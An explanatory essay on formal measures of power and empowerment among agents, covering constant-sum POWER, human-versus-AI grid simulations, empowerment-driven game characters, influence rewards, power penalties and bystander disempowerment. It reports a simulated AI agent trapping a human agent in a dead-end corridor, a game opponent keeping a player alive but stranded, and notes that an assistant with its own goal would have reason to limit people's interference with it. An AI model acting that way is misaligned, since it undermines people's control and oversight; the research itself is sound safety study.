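In the middle row Ben tosses a coin, so Ana cannot win more than half the rounds whatever she shows, and her POWER is 0. Ben's POWER is 1 because he could win every round by showing tails, although he actually wins only half. In the top row both players have a POWER of 1, since Ana wins every round and Ben could do so by switching to tails. Stavrianos describes two beginners at chess in the same way, since either could easily win by playing well against the other's mistakes. Ana's and Ben's figures are both correct, but the two players cannot both use that power in the same round. The separately maximized capacities for the lamp added up to more than one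 bit for the same reason.

The condition on the rewards is strict. If Ana's goal could change while Ben's stayed the same, her reward for some outcome would change and his would not, so the total would change, which the condition rules out. So either the rewards do not depend on anyone's type, as in matching pennies, or a change in one person's goal always comes with an offsetting change in someone else's. Few people who share a home or an office have goals linked like that, so the theorem describes an extreme case.

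### Does control get scarcer as people improve?

Stavrianos reads the theorem as a formal version of what he calls power-scarcity, the idea that in games with several players, one player's gain in POWER tends to reduce another's. Players who improve stop making mistakes that their opponents could exploit. He writes that POWER becomes scarcer as agents "get smarter and take available opportunities".

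Suppose a manager and a colleague want the same meeting room every week. The manager gets it whenever she books it, but she forgets in four weeks out of ten, and then the colleague, who always tries, gets it. The room is worth 1 and going without is worth 0, so the rewards add up to 1 every week. The manager's POWER is 1, because she could have the room every time. The colleague's is 0.4. The total is 1.4 because the weeks the manager forgets count toward both people's POWER, since she could have booked the room and her colleague can use it when she doesn't.

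Now an assistant books the room for the manager every week. The manager's POWER is still 1, even though she gets the room more often, because she could always have booked it herself. Her colleague's POWER falls to 0, so the total is 1. An assistant can therefore disempower a bystander just by correcting someone else's mistakes.

Scarcity does not have to increase at every step, however. In matching pennies, let Ana show heads half the time and Ben three-quarters of the time. Ana's POWER is 0.5 and Ben's is 0. Ana notices Ben's habit and switches to always showing heads, which raises her win rate from 50% to 75%. Her POWER is still 0.5, but Ben's jumps to 1 because she has become predictable, so the total triples from 0.5 to 1.5. The theorem establishes that total POWER is lowest at an equilibrium, but not that each improvement moves the players closer to one.

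One reader of the post objected that the result was obvious, since playing a zero-sum game better leaves opponents less room to get what they want. He didn't think the definition or the theorem added anything. Turner replied that he had expected total POWER to stay constant in a constant-sum game however people played, and had not believed the theorem at first. He also valued having a proof that used the same notion of power as the earlier results about single agents. Stavrianos added that he saw the constant-sum case as one end of a wider theory, in which scarcity would depend on how similar the players' goals are. The reader then reread the proof, realized that POWER holds everyone else's play fixed, and became somewhat more positive.

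Another reader was uneasy that total POWER is highest when everyone plays badly. He suggested defining "useful power" as a player's share of the total, so that a group could not become more powerful by becoming less competent. Turner answered that this would make the total look constant when it actually varies.

I think the objection holds for the theorem's endpoint.

At an equilibrium, each player's POWER is the reward they get, and those rewards add up to c by assumption. The useful part is about play away from equilibrium, where a fall in total POWER may mean only that players have stopped making mistakes.

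The theorem also covers only games in which everyone moves once, at the same time. Stavrianos left longer games for later work, and Turner noted that the definition misses the control people gain by committing first. In a game of chicken, a driver who visibly tears off the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. POWER takes the other driver's strategy as given, so it leaves out the first driver's influence on that strategy.

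### Two people who agree, and one dial

Two people can be rivals for control even when they want the same outcome. Suppose Ana and Ben share an office with one thermostat, which has eight settings. Whoever controls it has three bits of empowerment over the temperature and the other has none, even if they both want 20 degrees.

POWER gives a different result because it accounts for what people want. As before, each setting has a random value between 0 and 1 for each person. The table shows Ben's position when he and Ana have the same goals, unrelated goals, or opposite goals, where he likes least whatever she likes best.

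| Who sets the dial | Ben's empowerment | Ben's POWER, same goals | Ben's POWER, unrelated goals | Ben's POWER, opposite goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 3 bits | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Nobody (it is stuck at random) | 0 bits | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ana | 0 bits | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.11 |

If an assistant takes the dial from Ben and gives it to Ana, Ben loses all three bits of empowerment, whatever their goals are. His POWER doesn't change if their goals always match, and it falls to 0.11 if their goals are opposed. If an assistant repairs a stuck dial and gives it to Ana, Ben loses no empowerment, and he loses POWER only in the last column.

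The "same goals" column supports leaving control unshared only if Ana and Ben will agree about every temperature on every day. If they agree this week but Ben then catches a cold and wants the room warmer, he can do nothing about it. His measured empowerment is lower even while they agree, because the measure doesn't depend on what he wants.

An assistant can also make someone worse off without reducing their control. Suppose Ana has a lamp in her own room, and Ben, across the hall, dislikes the light under her door. If an assistant repairs her unreliable switch, she gains control and he may sleep worse, but he loses no control, because he never had any over her lamp.

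### How the correlation of goals changes competition

Most people's goals are neither identical nor opposite. In the post *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and Suo (2022) calculated POWER for two simulated agents on a grid, representing a human and a powerful AI. The human agent first learns the best way to pursue each of many randomly drawn goals while the AI agent moves at random. The AI agent then learns the best response to the human agent's behaviour, which stays fixed.

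Harris and Suo define POWER differently from Stavrianos. In their definition, the human agent's POWER is what it gets by keeping its old habits after the AI agent has adapted to them, with no chance for the human agent to adapt in turn. They chose this arrangement partly because a game can have several Nash equilibria, which would leave POWER undefined until someone picked one. The definition suits a human facing a much faster learner but is of little use for two evenly matched people.

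They compared the two agents' POWER for every pair of positions on the grid. A correlation of 1 means that positions that are better for one agent are also better for the other, and a negative correlation means that they tend to be worse. On a three-by-three grid where the agents could pass through each other, identical goals gave a correlation of 1. The human agent even had slightly more POWER in a corner with the AI agent in the centre (0.921) than with their positions swapped (0.914), because the AI agent could pursue their common goal more effectively.

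When the agents had unrelated goals, the correlation between their POWER fell to about −0.5. The human agent did best in the centre with the AI agent in a corner, where the AI had the fewest options. Harris and Suo gave the agents identical goals some of the time and unrelated goals the rest, to find when the competition disappeared. The correlation reached zero when the goals matched about 20% of the time. That threshold depends on the grid and on this way of mixing goals, so it isn't a general estimate of how much agreement people need.

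They then used a 31-cell maze, kept the goals unrelated, and added a rule that the agents could not share a cell. They tested short-sighted agents, which care almost entirely about the next step or two, and far-sighted ones.

| Correlation between the agents' POWER | Agents may overlap | Agents may not overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Forbidding the agents from occupying the same position made the short-sighted agents less opposed, because both had fewer moves when side by side and so did better apart. It made the far-sighted agents more opposed, because the AI agent could now stand at the mouth of a dead-end corridor and keep the human agent inside. The AI agent's POWER was highest in exactly the positions from which it could do this. This advantage appeared fairly abruptly as the agents became more far-sighted.

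The agents compete even when they can pass through each other because, as a footnote explains, each agent's reward depends on where both agents are. Whenever the AI agent moves, the human agent faces a new set of rewards. "Unrelated goals" here means that each agent cares, arbitrarily, about the other's position. If each cared only about its own cell, agents that could pass through each other would not affect each other, and the correlation would be exactly zero. So the correlation of −0.54 reflects a shared outcome that the modellers built in, while the effect of the blocked corridor comes from the maze itself. Harris and Suo describe their results as existence proofs based on anecdotal examples.

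No correlation in the maze came close to −1. Even agents with unrelated goals and a shared outcome had some positions that suited both.

### What "zero-sum" applies to

Some of the confusion comes from the term "zero-sum". Demski points out in *"Zero Sum" is a misnomer* that people use it for transfers of resources, such as theft or elections, while game theory applies it to utilities, the numbers that represent how strongly each player prefers one outcome to another. A fixed amount of a resource can produce very different amounts of satisfaction. For example, an office's rooms are available for a fixed number of hours, but if one colleague likes mornings and another likes afternoons, both can have what they want.

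Utilities also have no natural unit. Multiplying all of Ana's rewards by 100 leaves her preferences, and so the game, unchanged. But the rewards in matching pennies then no longer add up to a constant, and in the top row of the earlier table, total POWER goes from 2 to 101 although neither player can do anything new. Before adding up people's POWER, someone has to decide how one person's rewards compare with another's. Empowerment, measured in bits, avoids this problem because it doesn't use preferences, but it still depends on what counts as an outcome.

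Demski suggests a test that doesn't depend on units. A game is completely adversarial if no possible result is better for one player without being worse for another. A single Pareto improvement, which makes someone better off and nobody worse off, is enough to show that the game isn't zero-sum in the sense that matters. The same test works for control measured in bits. If Ana and Ben stop pressing the lamp's buttons at random and follow a rota, both gain control. Once they use the whole bit that a two-state lamp allows, one can gain only if the other loses.

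With three or more people, you can infer even less from a fixed total. Any two-player game becomes zero-sum if you add a third player whose payoff brings the total to zero, so two people in a zero-sum game can have fully aligned interests. For example, two colleagues who share their bookings may both gain slots that their manager loses.

Whether control is zero-sum also depends on what the outcome is compared with. A commenter on Demski's post imagined two people arm-wrestling for a candy bar. The contest is zero-sum compared with splitting the bar, a net gain compared with having no bar, and a net loss compared with having a bar each. Similarly, an assistant's effect on bystanders depends on the reference policy used for comparison.

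### The dispute in political theory

Political theorists have long debated whether power is zero-sum. Read (2011), in *Is Power Zero-sum or Variable-sum?*, traces the zero-sum view to antiquity. Thomas Hobbes described power in a contest as "the excess of the power of one above that of another", and the international relations scholar Robert Gilpin held that one state's gain in power is necessarily another's loss. If power means a lead over someone else, two people's leads add up to zero by definition. But Hobbes also defined power in *Leviathan* as a person's present means to obtain some future good, which doesn't require anyone else to lose. Read finds a similar shift in several later writers, who start with a neutral definition and then look for power only where people are in conflict. They call the cooperative part of the same relationship "influence" or "exchange".

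On the other side, the sociologist Talcott Parsons compared power to credit. Citizens who trust a government give it new capacity to act, as depositors let a bank create loans, and a collapse of trust can destroy power as a bank run destroys credit. Read thinks Parsons showed how total power can grow but never explained who receives the increase. He finds more promise in Mark Haugaard's account of elections, in which losers accept defeat because the rules preserve their chance of winning next time. Read also cites Keith Dowding's warning against the "blame fallacy", the assumption that if one person is powerless, someone powerful must be stopping them. The lamp example supports Dowding's warning, because when Ana and Ben both press at random, neither has any control, and nobody has taken it from them. Read doesn't claim to have settled the dispute, but his criteria for a better theory allow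 for mutual gains, mutual losses and transfers, depending on the circumstances.

### A checklist

Three questions help before calling a particular case zero-sum:

1. **Is the outcome shared?** List what each person is trying to affect and check whether the lists overlap. Ten colleagues competing for one room share an outcome, while two people with separate desk lamps do not. Check too whether the overlap is real or comes from the model, as it did when Harris and Suo's agents had rewards that depended on each other's position.
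2. **Can someone add options?** In the meeting-room example, if the office opens a second room at the same hours, the colleague gets back the six slots she lost and the manager keeps hers. The single room was rivalrous, but the office's situation was not zero-sum.
3. **Are other people's mistakes being counted as one's own control?** Calculate each person's control again with the others playing their best responses. If the total shrinks, part of it consisted of openings that people could not all have used at once. The fall can still be a real loss for one of them, like the colleague who used to get the room in four weeks out of ten.

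## How agents behave when they pursue control or influence over one another

Whether one person's control conflicts with another's depends partly on their surroundings, and an agent that acts on a measure of control changes those surroundings. Researchers have built such agents with several objectives. Nearly all of these agents operate in small games or simulations where every participant is a program, so the experiments are good evidence about what each objective rewards but much weaker evidence about how people would react.

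### A companion for a video game

Programmers usually write the behaviour of a non-player character, a figure in a video game that the software controls, by hand. The character then fails when the level or the rules change. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, in *Intrinsically motivated general companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, proposed in 2016 to drive a companion with empowerment instead. At every turn the character picks the action with the highest weighted sum of three kinds of empowerment. In the notation of a follow-up by Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, the rule is

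$$\pi(r_t)=\arg\max_{a_t}\Big(\alpha_A\,\mathbb E\big[\mathfrak E^{A,n}_{r_{t+2}}\big]+\alpha_P\,\mathbb E\big[\mathfrak E^{P,n}_{r_{t+1}}\big]+\alpha_T\,\mathbb E\big[\mathfrak E^{T,n}_{r_{t+2}}\big]\Big)$$

Here r is the state of the game, n is how many steps the calculation looks ahead, and the α's are weights the designer chooses. The first term is the character's own empowerment and the second is the player's. The third is transfer empowerment, the most information the character's actions could carry about what the player senses. The player moves directly after the character, so the rule evaluates the player's empowerment one step ahead. It evaluates the other two terms a step later, using a prediction of the player's move.

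The third term, transfer, keeps the companion near the player by rewarding it for being where its actions could affect what the player senses. The second term gives a companion on the far side of the map no reason to come closer, because it can't change the player's empowerment from there. CORDIS, the European Commission's portal for research it has funded, quotes Salge describing the companion's three motivations as staying alive, helping the player, and sustaining the player's empowerment.

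Suppose the player is in the front row of the nine-cell flat, and the character can either stand aside or stand in the doorway. If it stands aside, both have 3.17 bits of empowerment. If it stands in the doorway, the player has 1.58 bits and the character has 2, because it has less room there. With the transfer term left out and the other two terms weighted 0.5 each, standing aside scores 3.17 and standing in the doorway scores 1.79, so the character stands aside.

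### Changing one sign

If the player's weight changes to −0.5, standing aside scores 0 and blocking scores 0.21, so the character blocks the door. With equal and opposite weights, the character blocks whenever blocking reduces the player's control more than its own.

Guckelsberger and colleagues made this change to produce opponents, which they tested in a dungeon game where the player had to reach a goal tile. The weights were 0.5 on the opponent's own empowerment, −0.5 on the player's and 0.1 on transfer, with a lookahead of three steps. In an arena with a dividing wall, the opponent's behavior depended on the weights. An opponent that could shoot stayed in its own half, away from the narrow gaps where it would have had few moves, and killed the player with two shots if the player came in. When the researchers set the weight on the player's empowerment to −1 and cut the weight on the opponent's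 own to 0.1 or less, the opponent left its half, chased the player and shot. They call the first opponent an opportunist and the second a daredevil.

Another arena was a platform surrounded by lava, which took away one health point per turn. With no special abilities, the character walked up to the player and got in the way. Once it could push, it pushed the player into the lava and blocked every route back to the platform. The researchers then gave it the ability to heal others, which game designers seldom give to an enemy. It still pushed the player into the lava, but healed them whenever they were about to die, so they survived with too little health to get back.

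Two features of the set-up explain this. First, an action in the game succeeds with a probability equal to the remaining health divided by the maximum. For a player with one health point out of four, the choice between stepping away and staying gives 0.14 bits of empowerment instead of one. The player's empowerment was therefore already close to its minimum, and death would have lowered it only slightly. Second, the character can push a living player around, which adds to the character's own empowerment, as a movable box did for the agent next to it in the grid of Klyubin and colleagues. When Guckelsberger and colleagues lowered the weight on the character's own empowerment, the character let the player die.

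The companion's objective also includes the term that kept the player alive and trapped, but the positive weight on the player's control works against that term. A designer who gives an assistant any weight on its own empowerment gives it some reason to keep the people around it controllable, and if a person's own control has no weight, nothing in the formula offsets that reason.

The character also used objects that it had not been explicitly programmed to use. On a platform with a single healing tile, it took the tile when its own health was low, and pushed the player off if necessary. In a third arena, where triggers fired distant turrets, it stood by the trigger for whichever turret could hit the player at that moment. The player's senses include the player's own health, so transfer empowerment was highest near that trigger.

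These are descriptions of individual games, without scores or a comparison with other opponents. The character also assumed that the player picks moves at random, so in one scenario it flew out over the lava and expected the player to be as likely to follow as to stay on the platform. Guckelsberger and colleagues suggest it would be better to assume that the player also tries to increase their own empowerment. The calculation was exhaustive and looked only three steps ahead in a small dungeon, which is a much simpler setting than a household.

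### Robots with a human partner

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, applied the idea to robots. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws require a robot to avoid harming people, obey them, and protect itself, in that order of priority. Salge and Polani use empowerment to express similar aims: self-preservation, protection of the human partner, and responding to human actions. They argue that this approach, which they illustrate with proof-of-principle scenarios, needs no verbal understanding of human language and conventions and can cover many situations and types of robot body.

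The last aim needs influence to run in the opposite direction from the game, where transfer empowerment measured what the character could do to the player's senses. A robot responds to a person when the person can change its behaviour, so the relevant quantity is the information the person's actions could carry about the robot.

The proposal is framed around one human partner. With several people, the sum needs a weight for each:

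$$\alpha_R\,\mathfrak E^{R}+\sum_i \alpha_i\,\mathfrak E^{i}$$

where R is the robot and i runs over the people present. A beneficiary has a positive weight, a bystander has a weight of zero, and a negative weight reproduces the dungeon opponent. Protecting two people can then conflict in the way it did with the cabinet and the two flats. Obedience can conflict as well, and more directly. If the robot can do one of eight things next and two people instruct it independently, its next action is an outcome with eight possible values. By the budget for shared outcomes, the two people's effective control over the robot adds up to at most three bits. Making the robot more responsive to one of them can use up what was left for the other.

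### A reward for changing what others do

Transfer empowerment measures what one agent *could* do to another's senses. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead rewarded agents for the influence they actually had on others' actions. They worked in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Agent k's reward at each moment is αe + βc, where e is what it earns in the game and c is its social influence:

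$$c_t^k=\sum_{j\ne k}D_{KL}\Big[\,p(a_t^j\mid a_t^k,s_t^j)\;\Big\|\;\sum_{\tilde a_t^k}p(a_t^j\mid \tilde a_t^k,s_t^j)\,p(\tilde a_t^k\mid s_t^j)\Big]$$

The formula compares two predictions of what agent j will do. The left one uses k's actual action. The right one averages over the actions ã that k might have taken in the same situation, so it predicts j's action without knowing k's. $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two predictions are. If k's action made no difference to j, the predictions are the same and the reward is zero.

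Suppose Ben must choose between a left and a right corridor. Ana points left or right equally often, and he follows her nine times in ten. An onlooker who didn't see her point would give him a 50% chance of going left, but when she points left the chance is 90%. The divergence between the two predictions is 0.53 bits, whichever way she points. If she points left only one time in ten, he goes left 18% of the time overall. Pointing left now earns her 1.79 bits because it is unusual, and pointing right earns 0.04. Her average is 0.21 bits, so she would earn more over time by varying her signals.

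That average is the mutual information between the two agents' actions, so Jaques and colleagues call the reward a social form of empowerment. It corresponds to effective empowerment, with another agent's next action as the outcome.

### Apples, a river and a locked box

The tests were two five-agent games in which each apple is worth one point. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and an agent can't pick apples while cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are more of them nearby, so picking too fast ruins the orchard. An agent can also give up one point to make another lose 50. In both games everyone does better if everyone cooperates, but each agent gains in the short run by not cooperating.

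Jaques and colleagues tried three versions of the reward. In the basic version, only some of the agents received it, and only for influencing agents that did not. In the second, agents could send each other symbols, and the reward applied to the influence of those messages. In the third, each agent learned its own model of how the others respond and used it to estimate its influence, so no central program had to access the other agents' internal workings. The table shows the five agents' combined points at the end of training. The second row gives the results of an earlier method that penalizes an agent when its reward differs too much from the group's, which requires agents to see each other's rewards.

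| Training | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Game reward only | 89 | 485 |
| Penalty for unequal rewards | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence estimated with a learned model | 392 | 588 |

Every version of the influence reward beat the game reward alone, but none beat the earlier method in both games. The figures come from the best settings found in a search, with five runs each. Jaques and colleagues discarded Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to pick apples. Such runs score high because one fewer agent is picking apples.

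A recording of Cleanup shows how influence could help. While the other agents wandered about as they waited, the agent trained for influence moved only to go after an apple, so its movements became a signal. When it set off towards an apple that a neighbour couldn't see, the neighbour could infer that an apple was there and changed its plans.

In a separate test, one agent was trapped in a box, and another could either open the box or collect apples from an endless supply outside. An agent rewarded only for apples never opened the box. With the influence reward, the agent opened it in 88% of runs, usually within the first few steps, and its influence score jumped when it did.

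### Why influence is neither help nor harm

The influence formula does not account for how the other agent fares. Suppose again that Ben follows Ana's pointing nine times in ten. If she knows which corridor leads to his meeting, he benefits. Suppose instead that she blocks one corridor at random with a trolley, leaving just enough room to squeeze past, and he takes the free one nine times in ten. Her influence is 0.53 bits in both cases, but in the first Ben keeps both options and learns something, while in the second he has practically lost an option.

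The box test has the same ambiguity. The special action opened the box, so the only large influence available was a helpful one. An action that shut a free agent in the box would also have changed what that agent did next, and would have earned a reward at that moment.

Over a longer period, an agent rewarded for influence gains from keeping others able to respond in different ways. The mutual information between two agents' actions can't exceed the variety in either one's actions, so the influence-seeker gets no reward from an agent that can only do one thing. But the variety doesn't have to reflect the other agent's own choices, since a person who always goes where someone else points allows the maximum influence.

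Jaques and colleagues write that an agent may be able to influence another in a non-cooperative way, and that the result may depend on the environment and on the balance between the influence reward and the game reward. They think that messages avoid this problem because the listener learns which action to take from the game reward alone and can ignore messages, so it should respond only to those that help it. Across 100 training set-ups per game, agents that were influenced more by messages also earned more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest.

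That argument works better for messages than for blocked corridors, because an agent can ignore a message but not a trolley in its way. Even for messages, the argument assumes that the listener meets the same speaker repeatedly and can learn to distrust it. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that it might fail in one-off encounters, where the speaker can lie without consequence. The correlations may also have a common cause, since a set-up that trains agents well may make them better at both listening and picking.

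Training agents directly for the group's total reward raised the total in both games. In Cleanup, though, every solution that scored more than 20 points in total, among the settings tested, left at least one agent with nothing, so training for the group's total does not guarantee that each member benefits.

### What later work changed

Later researchers defined influence differently, and some tried to separate useful influence from other kinds. In *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Du, Ye and colleagues (2023) reward agents for reaching situations in which they can affect one another, whichever action they then take. For example, a robot close to another and in its path can affect it with almost any move, while a robot across the room can't. They measure this by how much information one agent's action carries about another's next state,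 given the present situation. This is closer to empowerment than the influence reward is, because it concerns states and rewards the opportunity to act.

An earlier method, PMIC, handles the ambiguity more directly. It increases the mutual information between the team's joint actions and the state of the world for behaviour associated with good collaboration, and decreases it for behaviour associated with poor collaboration. The method needs a standard for "good", which in this line of work is a reward shared by the whole team. That works for a team with one goal, but applying it to a manager and her colleagues would mean assuming that they don't disagree.

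Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, question whether giving others more options is helpful. In their example, two players must both reach a star, and one of them can step on a key that opens a lock. If the lock is on the other player's best route, that player gains an option and becomes surer of where to go. If the key opens other locks instead, the player gains useless options. Their method credits each trained agent for making its teammates more certain of their next action and for bringing the teammates' preferences into line.

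This can move in the opposite direction from effective empowerment, which falls when a player becomes certain of one route, even if an open door has increased what the player could do. But a partner who blocked all routes except one would also make the player certain, and a score based on certainty alone would give that partner credit.

### Two pendulums joined by a tendon

Shah and colleagues removed the interest in other agents. Each agent maximizes its own empowerment, or that of one other agent it is told to serve, with no task or other reward. The calculation treats everyone else's actions as noise.

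In the smaller of the two experiments, each of two agents can twist the hinge of its own pendulum, and an elastic tendon connects the tips. Each agent's empowerment counts only its influence over its own pendulum's angle. This gives it a reason to swing the pendulum up and hold it there, because gravity magnifies a small push at the top and counteracts it at the bottom. The agents look 1.3 seconds ahead. After that time, a brief push to an ordinary one-metre pendulum without a tendon has changed its angle about 37 times as much from the top as from the bottom.

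Shah and colleagues varied the maximum torque, or twisting force, of each agent. If one was much stronger, it usually reached the top, stayed there, and held the weaker one down through the tendon. If their strengths were similar, they could reach the top together. Below a torque of about 0.5, neither reached the top.

When both pendulums stood upright, each agent generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent has when it holds the other down. Both agents still had plenty of control, but a strong agent gives up some of its own by letting the other stand upright. The objective doesn't reward an agent for accepting that loss, and the agents cooperated only where neither could overpower the other.

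In another version of the experiment, the right-hand agent maximized the left-hand agent's empowerment instead of its own, while the left-hand agent remained selfish. The left pendulum reached the top across a much larger range of strengths, including some at which it was too weak to do so on its own. The stronger the helper was, the weaker the left agent could be and still reach the top. Selfish agents had used the same kind of strength to hold a neighbour down. The helper's own angle did not count toward its objective, so it had no reason to protect that angle.

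### A flock that splits, and a flock that follows

The larger experiment used 125 simulated birds that fly at constant speed and tend to turn towards the average heading of their neighbours. Each bird could also steer, and its empowerment measured only its control over its own heading. When no bird steered to increase its empowerment, the birds soon flew in one direction and average empowerment fell steadily, though no bird had to take control from another for this to happen. A bird among aligned neighbours has little control over its heading because its tendency to align with them soon corrects any turn it makes.

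When each bird steered to maximize its own empowerment, average empowerment stayed much higher and the flock never settled on one direction. It formed a band that wrapped around the simulated space, with birds flying in two opposite directions. Where neighbours fly both ways, their pulls partly cancel and a bird's own steering counts for more, which is probably why the split preserved control. Nobody programmed this pattern, and the birds had no shared objective. Agents that each pursue their own control can therefore reach an arrangement that suits most of them, at least when no agent is stronger than the rest.

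In another run, with 100 birds, one was chosen as leader and kept maximizing its own empowerment, while the other 99 maximized the leader's. The leader's empowerment rose, and it flew against the rest of the flock, which flew in line with each other. This fits the mechanics of the pendulum, because a bird heading directly against its neighbours is balanced like an upright pendulum, and a slight turn to either side lets their pull carry it further round.

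Shah and colleagues describe the 99 followers as giving up their own directional freedom for this. The size of that loss depends on the reference policy. The followers lost a lot compared with the selfish flock, but they may have lost little compared with the flock that doesn't steer for empowerment, since those birds also end up in line. An important difference from the manager's case is that the followers were carrying out an objective to serve the leader, whereas the manager's colleagues haven't agreed to serve the manager.

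### A penalty on power

Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, tried to stop agents from acquiring too much power over each other. They define the power of agent j over agent i as the amount of reward that i would lose if j spent a single step trying to hurt it:

$$\text{power}(i,j\mid s,\pi)=r+\mathbb E\big[U_i(s')\big]-\min_{a_j}\Big(r_{a_j}+\mathbb E\big[U_i(s'_{a_j})\big]\Big)$$

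The first part is the reward i expects if everyone acts as usual, where r is the immediate reward and U is the future reward. The second is the reward i expects after j's most damaging action. Because the unit is reward, this measure, unlike empowerment, requires knowing what i wants. It is also relative, so if every action available to j reduces i's reward by ten points, j has no power over i, because j's choice makes no difference.

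Each agent maximizes its task reward minus λ times the power that others have over it, summed over time, where λ sets how much weight the agent gives to its vulnerability. In one example, an agent can choose a safe payoff of 2 or a payoff of 3 that its partner can reduce to zero. The risky option is worth 3 − 3λ, so the agent should choose the safe one once λ exceeds 1/3.

The penalty has to apply in every situation, including those that arise only after something has gone wrong. If it applied only at the start, an agent whose partner had already misbehaved would have no further reason to be careful, and would trust the partner more than before. Li and Dennis prove that when the penalty applies everywhere, there is always an equilibrium, a set of policies in which each agent's behaviour is the best trade-off given the others'. John Nash's theorem doesn't cover this case directly, because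 the payoffs now depend on the strategies. Li and Dennis therefore construct a second game, in which one player's partner occasionally turns hostile for one step, and show that its equilibria correspond to those of the first.

One experiment tested two training methods in a version of Overcooked with two cooks, who each have access to a different ingredient. The cooks share a pot in the middle, and each also has a private pot farther away. The pair can make nine soups if one cook uses the shared pot and the other a private one, but only eight if both use their private pots. The shared pot is faster, but a cook passing by can ruin the soup by adding a wrong ingredient.

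Agents trained only to make soup earned about 105 points, and each could reduce the other's reward by more than 200. Li and Dennis's better method, PRIM, calculates the penalty at every step and adds it to the training reward. With PRIM, the agents' reward fell by about a tenth, to 94 points, and their power over each other fell by more than half, to 86 over one cook and 77 over the other. The drop in reward matches the difference between nine soups and eight, so the cooks seem to have reduced their power mainly by no longer sharing a pot.

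In a second version, a wrong ingredient caused an explosion with a penalty of 100,000 points, and the researchers set λ to 0.0001. PRIM again earned 94 points and kept the power over each cook at roughly 130 to 140. Training for the task alone left that power above 100,000 on average. The other method, which makes the partner act hostile at random moments during training, also left it very high, because with λ this small the partner misbehaves about once in 10,000 steps, too rarely for the agents to learn much from it.

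These cooks all share one reward, although the theorem also covers agents with different goals. The measure accounts for only one hostile step, so it can miss control that builds up through many ordinary, individually harmless moves, such as a series of room bookings.

Each agent is penalized for the power that others have over it. When all agents have the same reward, an agent that protects its own reward also protects everyone else's. But an assistant with its own goal would have a reason to limit how much people, including those it serves, can interfere with it. Protecting a bystander would require penalizing the assistant's power over the bystander's reward. The assistant would then need to know what the bystander wants, and researchers turned to empowerment to avoid needing that information.

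## Measuring what a bystander loses when an assistant serves someone else

Yang and colleagues used empowerment to measure what a bystander loses, starting from care work. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) noted in a conference abstract, *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance*, that a carer often wants to support someone's general independence rather than help with one task, and that family members or other carers usually share the space. In November 2025 the three released a full paper on simulated assistants, *When Empowerment Disempowers*. They later rewrote it with a fourth author, Zhang, as *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, adding a formal definition, a theorem and 400 random test layouts.

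### The procedure

The later paper's procedure has four steps:

1. **Fix how the people behave.** The beneficiary, whom Yang and colleagues call the user, and the bystander each have a goal cell on a grid. Each follows A*, a standard program that finds a shortest route. The rule never changes during the experiment.
2. **Train the assistant for the beneficiary alone.** It learns by trial and error over 250 rounds, 1.25 million time steps in all, in episodes of 50 steps.
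3. **Choose a reference policy.** Yang and colleagues use an assistant that acts at random.
4. **Compare the bystander's empowerment** under the trained assistant with her empowerment under the reference policy.

Write $J_B^E(\pi)$ for the bystander's effective empowerment added up over an episode in which the assistant follows policy π. The trained assistant disempowers the bystander if

$$J_B^E(\pi_A)<J_B^E(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

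This comparison doesn't include reward. If the assistant closes off the rest of the grid, a bystander counts as disempowered even if she still reaches her goal on time. Missing her goal doesn't necessarily count as disempowerment.

The program estimates empowerment by simulation. From a given state, it fixes the person's first move, then has her move at random for the rest of the three-step horizon. Everyone else moves at random throughout. The program repeats this many times for each possible first move and records the cell she ends up in. The estimate is the mutual information between her first move and her final cell.

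This is much smaller than the quantity in the definition, which counts her whole sequence of moves. Suppose she stands far from any wall and can stay put or step in four directions. Three steps can take her to 25 cells, so her empowerment is 4.64 bits. If she picks all three moves at random, her effective empowerment is 4.25 bits. The simulation measures only the effect of her first move, which the two random moves after it partly undo, and gives 0.71 bits. The estimate can still show which of two positions is more open, but losing a bit no longer means having half as many options, as it did in the nine-cell flat.

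### The tradeoff theorem

A local tradeoff action is one that raises the beneficiary's empowerment and lowers the bystander's in a given state. Moving the cabinet from the beneficiary's door to the bystander's door is an example, but moving it to an empty corner is not, because the bystander loses nothing.

Yang and colleagues prove that such actions add up to bystander disempowerment if

$$\eta\,\delta_B>\varepsilon_{\text{out}}$$

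Here δ_B is the least that the bystander loses when the assistant takes a tradeoff action, η measures how often the trained assistant takes one, and ε_out is the most that the bystander can gain from everything else the assistant does. Suppose an assistant takes tradeoff actions in 20% of steps, and each costs the bystander at least 0.5 bits. That is an average loss of at least 0.1 bits per step. If the rest of its behaviour gives back at most 0.04 bits per step, she ends up at least 0.06 bits per step worse off. The reasoning fits on one line:

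$$J_B^E(\pi_{\text{ref}})-J_B^E(\pi_A)\;\ge\;\eta\,\delta_B-\varepsilon_{\text{out}}\;>\;0$$

The theorem proves little beyond this sum. It shows that the bystander loses overall if the assistant harms her often, by at least a known amount, and there is a known limit on what she gets back. It doesn't show whether training an assistant to empower one person will produce an assistant like that, which a developer would want to know.

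Answering it would require showing that in many states, every action that is best for the beneficiary also hurts the bystander. That is true if the cabinet can go in only one place, but not if an empty corner would work just as well.

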